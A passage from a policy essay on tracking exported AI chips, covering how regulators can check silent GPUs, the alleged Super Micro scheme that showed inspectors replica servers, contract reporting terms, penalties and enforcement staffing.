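An owner may say that its missing GPUs broke. The regulator can check this against ordinary failure rates. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the United States, where operators physically replaced about 0.45% of the GPUs a year.

At that rate, a customer with 200 GPUs would replace about one a year. If failures were independent, the chance of five or more failures in a year would be about 0.2%. If the customer reports 20 dead GPUs in a year, that is more than twenty times the usual number, and the customer should be able to show the dead units.

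The 0.45% figure is only a rough guide because it represents about five replacements a year among 1,056 GPUs, and a few more or fewer would change it noticeably. The rate at one well-run American centre is also weak evidence for the rate in a hot, dusty building with unreliable power. A flood could destroy 200 GPUs at once, but the wreckage would remain as evidence of the loss.

At this rate, about 45 GPUs in a cohort of 10,000 would fail and need replacing each year, or fewer than four a month. Most of the 300 that fail to report in the example would therefore have to be temporarily offline, in storage or at isolated sites. But if nobody removed the dead GPUs from the register, 135 would have accumulated after three years.

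### From a question to an inspection

Follow-up should start with the cheapest check and become more intrusive only if the owner can't account for the chips. Avellar and Grunewald recommend this approach, with remote timing checks first and video or site visits when something looks wrong.

The regulator first writes to the buyer, and can ask where the silent GPUs are, why they aren't reporting, and when they will start again. The buyer can account for any working GPU by connecting it to a nearby landmark. In the example with small cohorts, the regulator writes to one company, rather than to all 50 as it would have to with the single large cohort. A letter does warn a smuggler, so investigators who already have other evidence may prefer to visit unannounced.

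If the explanation is that the GPUs are stored or offline, an auditor can ask for a video tour. Staff carry a camera through the building while the auditor tells them where to go, which racks to open and which serial numbers to show. The auditor can also give them a code to hold up to prove that the video is live. A tour costs little, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI can now generate convincing fake video in real time. The auditor has reason to lower a case's priority after a good video and to raise it if staff refuse to give a tour.

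The next step is to inspect particular GPUs. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would choose serial numbers at random, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those GPUs to a nearby American embassy, consulate or commercial office. The short deadline makes it difficult to bring a GPU back from another country in time. BIS would return the GPUs after checking them.

Suppose 150 of a customer's 200 GPUs are in China. If BIS asks for five at random, the chance that all five are among the 50 still in Malaysia is less than one in a thousand. If only 20 are in China, the customer can produce all five 59% of the time. If BIS asks for 20 instead, that falls to about 11%.

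Avellar and Grunewald think return requests would burden owners little, since data centres already swap out faulty GPUs. That is true of an occasional random request, but taking 20 GPUs from a customer who normally replaces one a year would be disruptive, particularly if all 20 are running the same job. BIS could lend replacements from a reserve stock, as Avellar and Grunewald suggest, or go straight to an inspection when it needs a large sample.

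An inspector can examine many GPUs in one visit. The visit should be unannounced, because an owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment out beforehand or bring something in. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act's "periodic" audits don't have to be unannounced.

### The Super Micro replicas

The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* summarises the March 2026 indictment of three men associated with Super Micro. The indictment alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that a logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

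When the manufacturer audited the buyer in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas, some of which they reused for a Commerce Department inspection. Beforehand, a contractor named Ting-Wei Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, while surveillance cameras recorded them.

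*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes further allegations in the indictment that one defendant arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data-centre space for everything it had ordered. Avellar and Grunewald add that during the inspection one defendant pretended to be an assistant from a local law firm.

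AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty, and the third man, Ruei-Tsang Chang, has not appeared in court. The accusations against both men are unproven. Prosecutors have not charged the company.

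If the account is right, checking serial numbers can show only that the right labels are in the building. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then switching chips on and requesting an attestation, which a replica can't produce. The inspector wouldn't need to test every server. If half the servers in a warehouse were replicas, the chance that ten picked at random would all be genuine is about one in a thousand.

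Inspectors should connect to each server directly and time the answer, so that a GPU elsewhere can't reply on its behalf. If the inspector is in Kuala Lumpur, an answer from a GPU in Hong Kong, about 2,500 km away, would take at least 17 ms. Inspectors should also check the identity of everyone who meets them against a list the company supplied in advance.

The replicas only had to look right because the servers were supposed to be in storage, where nobody expects them to run. A register should therefore limit how long a chip can count as stored, perhaps to 90 days, before the owner must switch it on or let someone test it. At $30,000 each, $2.5 billion would buy about 83,000 GPUs, though part of the money paid for the rest of each server. Tens of thousands of GPUs that never sent a report would have stood out in any count of silent chips by customer. The false leases might have reassured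 an official who read only the paperwork, but an inspector visiting the address could have seen whether the building had room and power for so many machines.

### What silence can prove

Silence alone doesn't prove that anybody broke export law. Criminal prosecutors must prove diversion beyond reasonable doubt, while BIS, in its own civil proceedings, must show only that a violation is more likely than not. A silent GPU from the cohort of 10,000 has a 40% chance of being diverted, which is too low for either standard. A customer whose 200 GPUs have all gone silent looks much more suspicious, but a lost internet connection in the customer's building could have the same effect. The case becomes strong when weeks pass and the customer can neither explain the silence nor produce a single GPU.

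A sales contract or an export licence could avoid this difficulty by making a missing report a breach in itself. BIS can make verification a condition of an export, and NVIDIA has made Fleet Intelligence a condition for foreign neoclouds. A term might require the buyer to have each GPU report once a month, or to account for any GPU that misses a report within 14 days. The seller or regulator would then have to prove only that no report arrived. The buyer, who is best placed to know where the GPU is, would have to explain why.

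A contract term that requires GPUs to report is fair only if it allows for breakdowns, transit, storage and isolated sites. If reports are counted anonymously, nobody can tell which GPU failed to report, so the term has to set a target for the customer's GPUs as a group, such as 95% reporting each month. An honest customer with 200 GPUs, each with a 3% chance of failing to report in a given month for ordinary reasons, would miss that target in about one month out of 25. The customer should therefore be asked to explain a missed target, and only a failure to answer should count as a breach.

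A contract binds only the people who agreed to it. If the Malaysian company resells its GPUs, the new owner hasn't promised to report unless the first contract required the company to pass on that duty. A licence condition has more force because BIS can penalise the exporter directly, but it covers only sales that need a licence. Neither applies to chips shipped before the reporting requirement existed, so the owner of an older GPU that stops reporting may not have breached any obligation.

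Chips that stop reporting can also create obligations for the seller, whose liability for a later diversion depends on what it knew. Avellar and Grunewald explain that under BIS guidance, a company can't protect itself by avoiding information about warning signs. It is arguably a warning sign when a customer's whole order hasn't reported for three months and the customer won't say why. A seller that shipped another order anyway would find it harder to plead ignorance, and so might one that chose never to check how many chips had stopped reporting.

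The Chip Security Act would also put the first burden on companies. According to the CAIS Action Fund, they would keep the location data themselves unless there was a problem to report. Under the House committee's version, they would have to notify BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that "any" covered product has not been diverted, which fits a system that checks each chip by its identity. It is unclear whether a company could comply by reporting that 494 of 10,000 GPUs had failed to confirm their location, without saying which ones. The Commerce Department would have to settle that in its rule.

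### Penalties for the buyer

Once an investigation has confirmed a diversion, the penalty should fall on the buyer, because revoking a silent GPU's credential takes away something the holder isn't using. *Superintelligence Strategy* lists fines, criminal charges and a ban on future shipments. BIS can impose civil penalties on foreign companies by itself, but in a criminal case the Justice Department must indict someone and get them into an American court. The main charge against the Super Micro defendants carries up to 20 years in prison, but that has little effect on a defendant who stays abroad. A ban on shipments doesn't require an arrest, since NVIDIA and its distributors can stop selling to the buyer.

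The ban should extend to the people who control the company, or they could set up a new one and order again. It should not apply to every buyer whose GPUs stop reporting. A buyer who carelessly broke a reporting term might lose the right to buy without inspections, while one who showed replicas to an inspector should lose access to the chips altogether.

### What BIS has the staff to pursue

BIS can't investigate every chip that stops reporting. If 100,000 GPUs had to report and 3% failed each month, there would be 3,000 cases a month, or 300 for each of the ten extra employees that the Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to require. Transformer describes BIS's resources as "extremely constrained". The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think that even this would not fully close the gap.

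Grouping the GPUs by customer makes the work manageable. If the 100,000 belonged to 500 customers with 200 each, BIS could ask only about customers with at least 15 silent GPUs. Independent faults would cause an honest customer to reach that threshold about once in a thousand months, or one false alarm every two months across all 500. Network failures would add more, though a letter should clear up most of those. However, a customer who diverted only five GPUs would usually escape detection.

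The seller could send the first letter, and private auditors could run the video tours and inspections, leaving BIS to handle return requests and the cases that remain suspicious. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS accredit these auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. Return requests would need trained staff and secure storage at American embassies, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

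Private auditors bring their own risk, as the alleged "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case suggests. An auditor whom the buyer chooses and pays has a reason not to find problems. BIS could reduce that risk by assigning auditors at random, paying them from a common fund, and having its own inspectors repeat a few of their visits.
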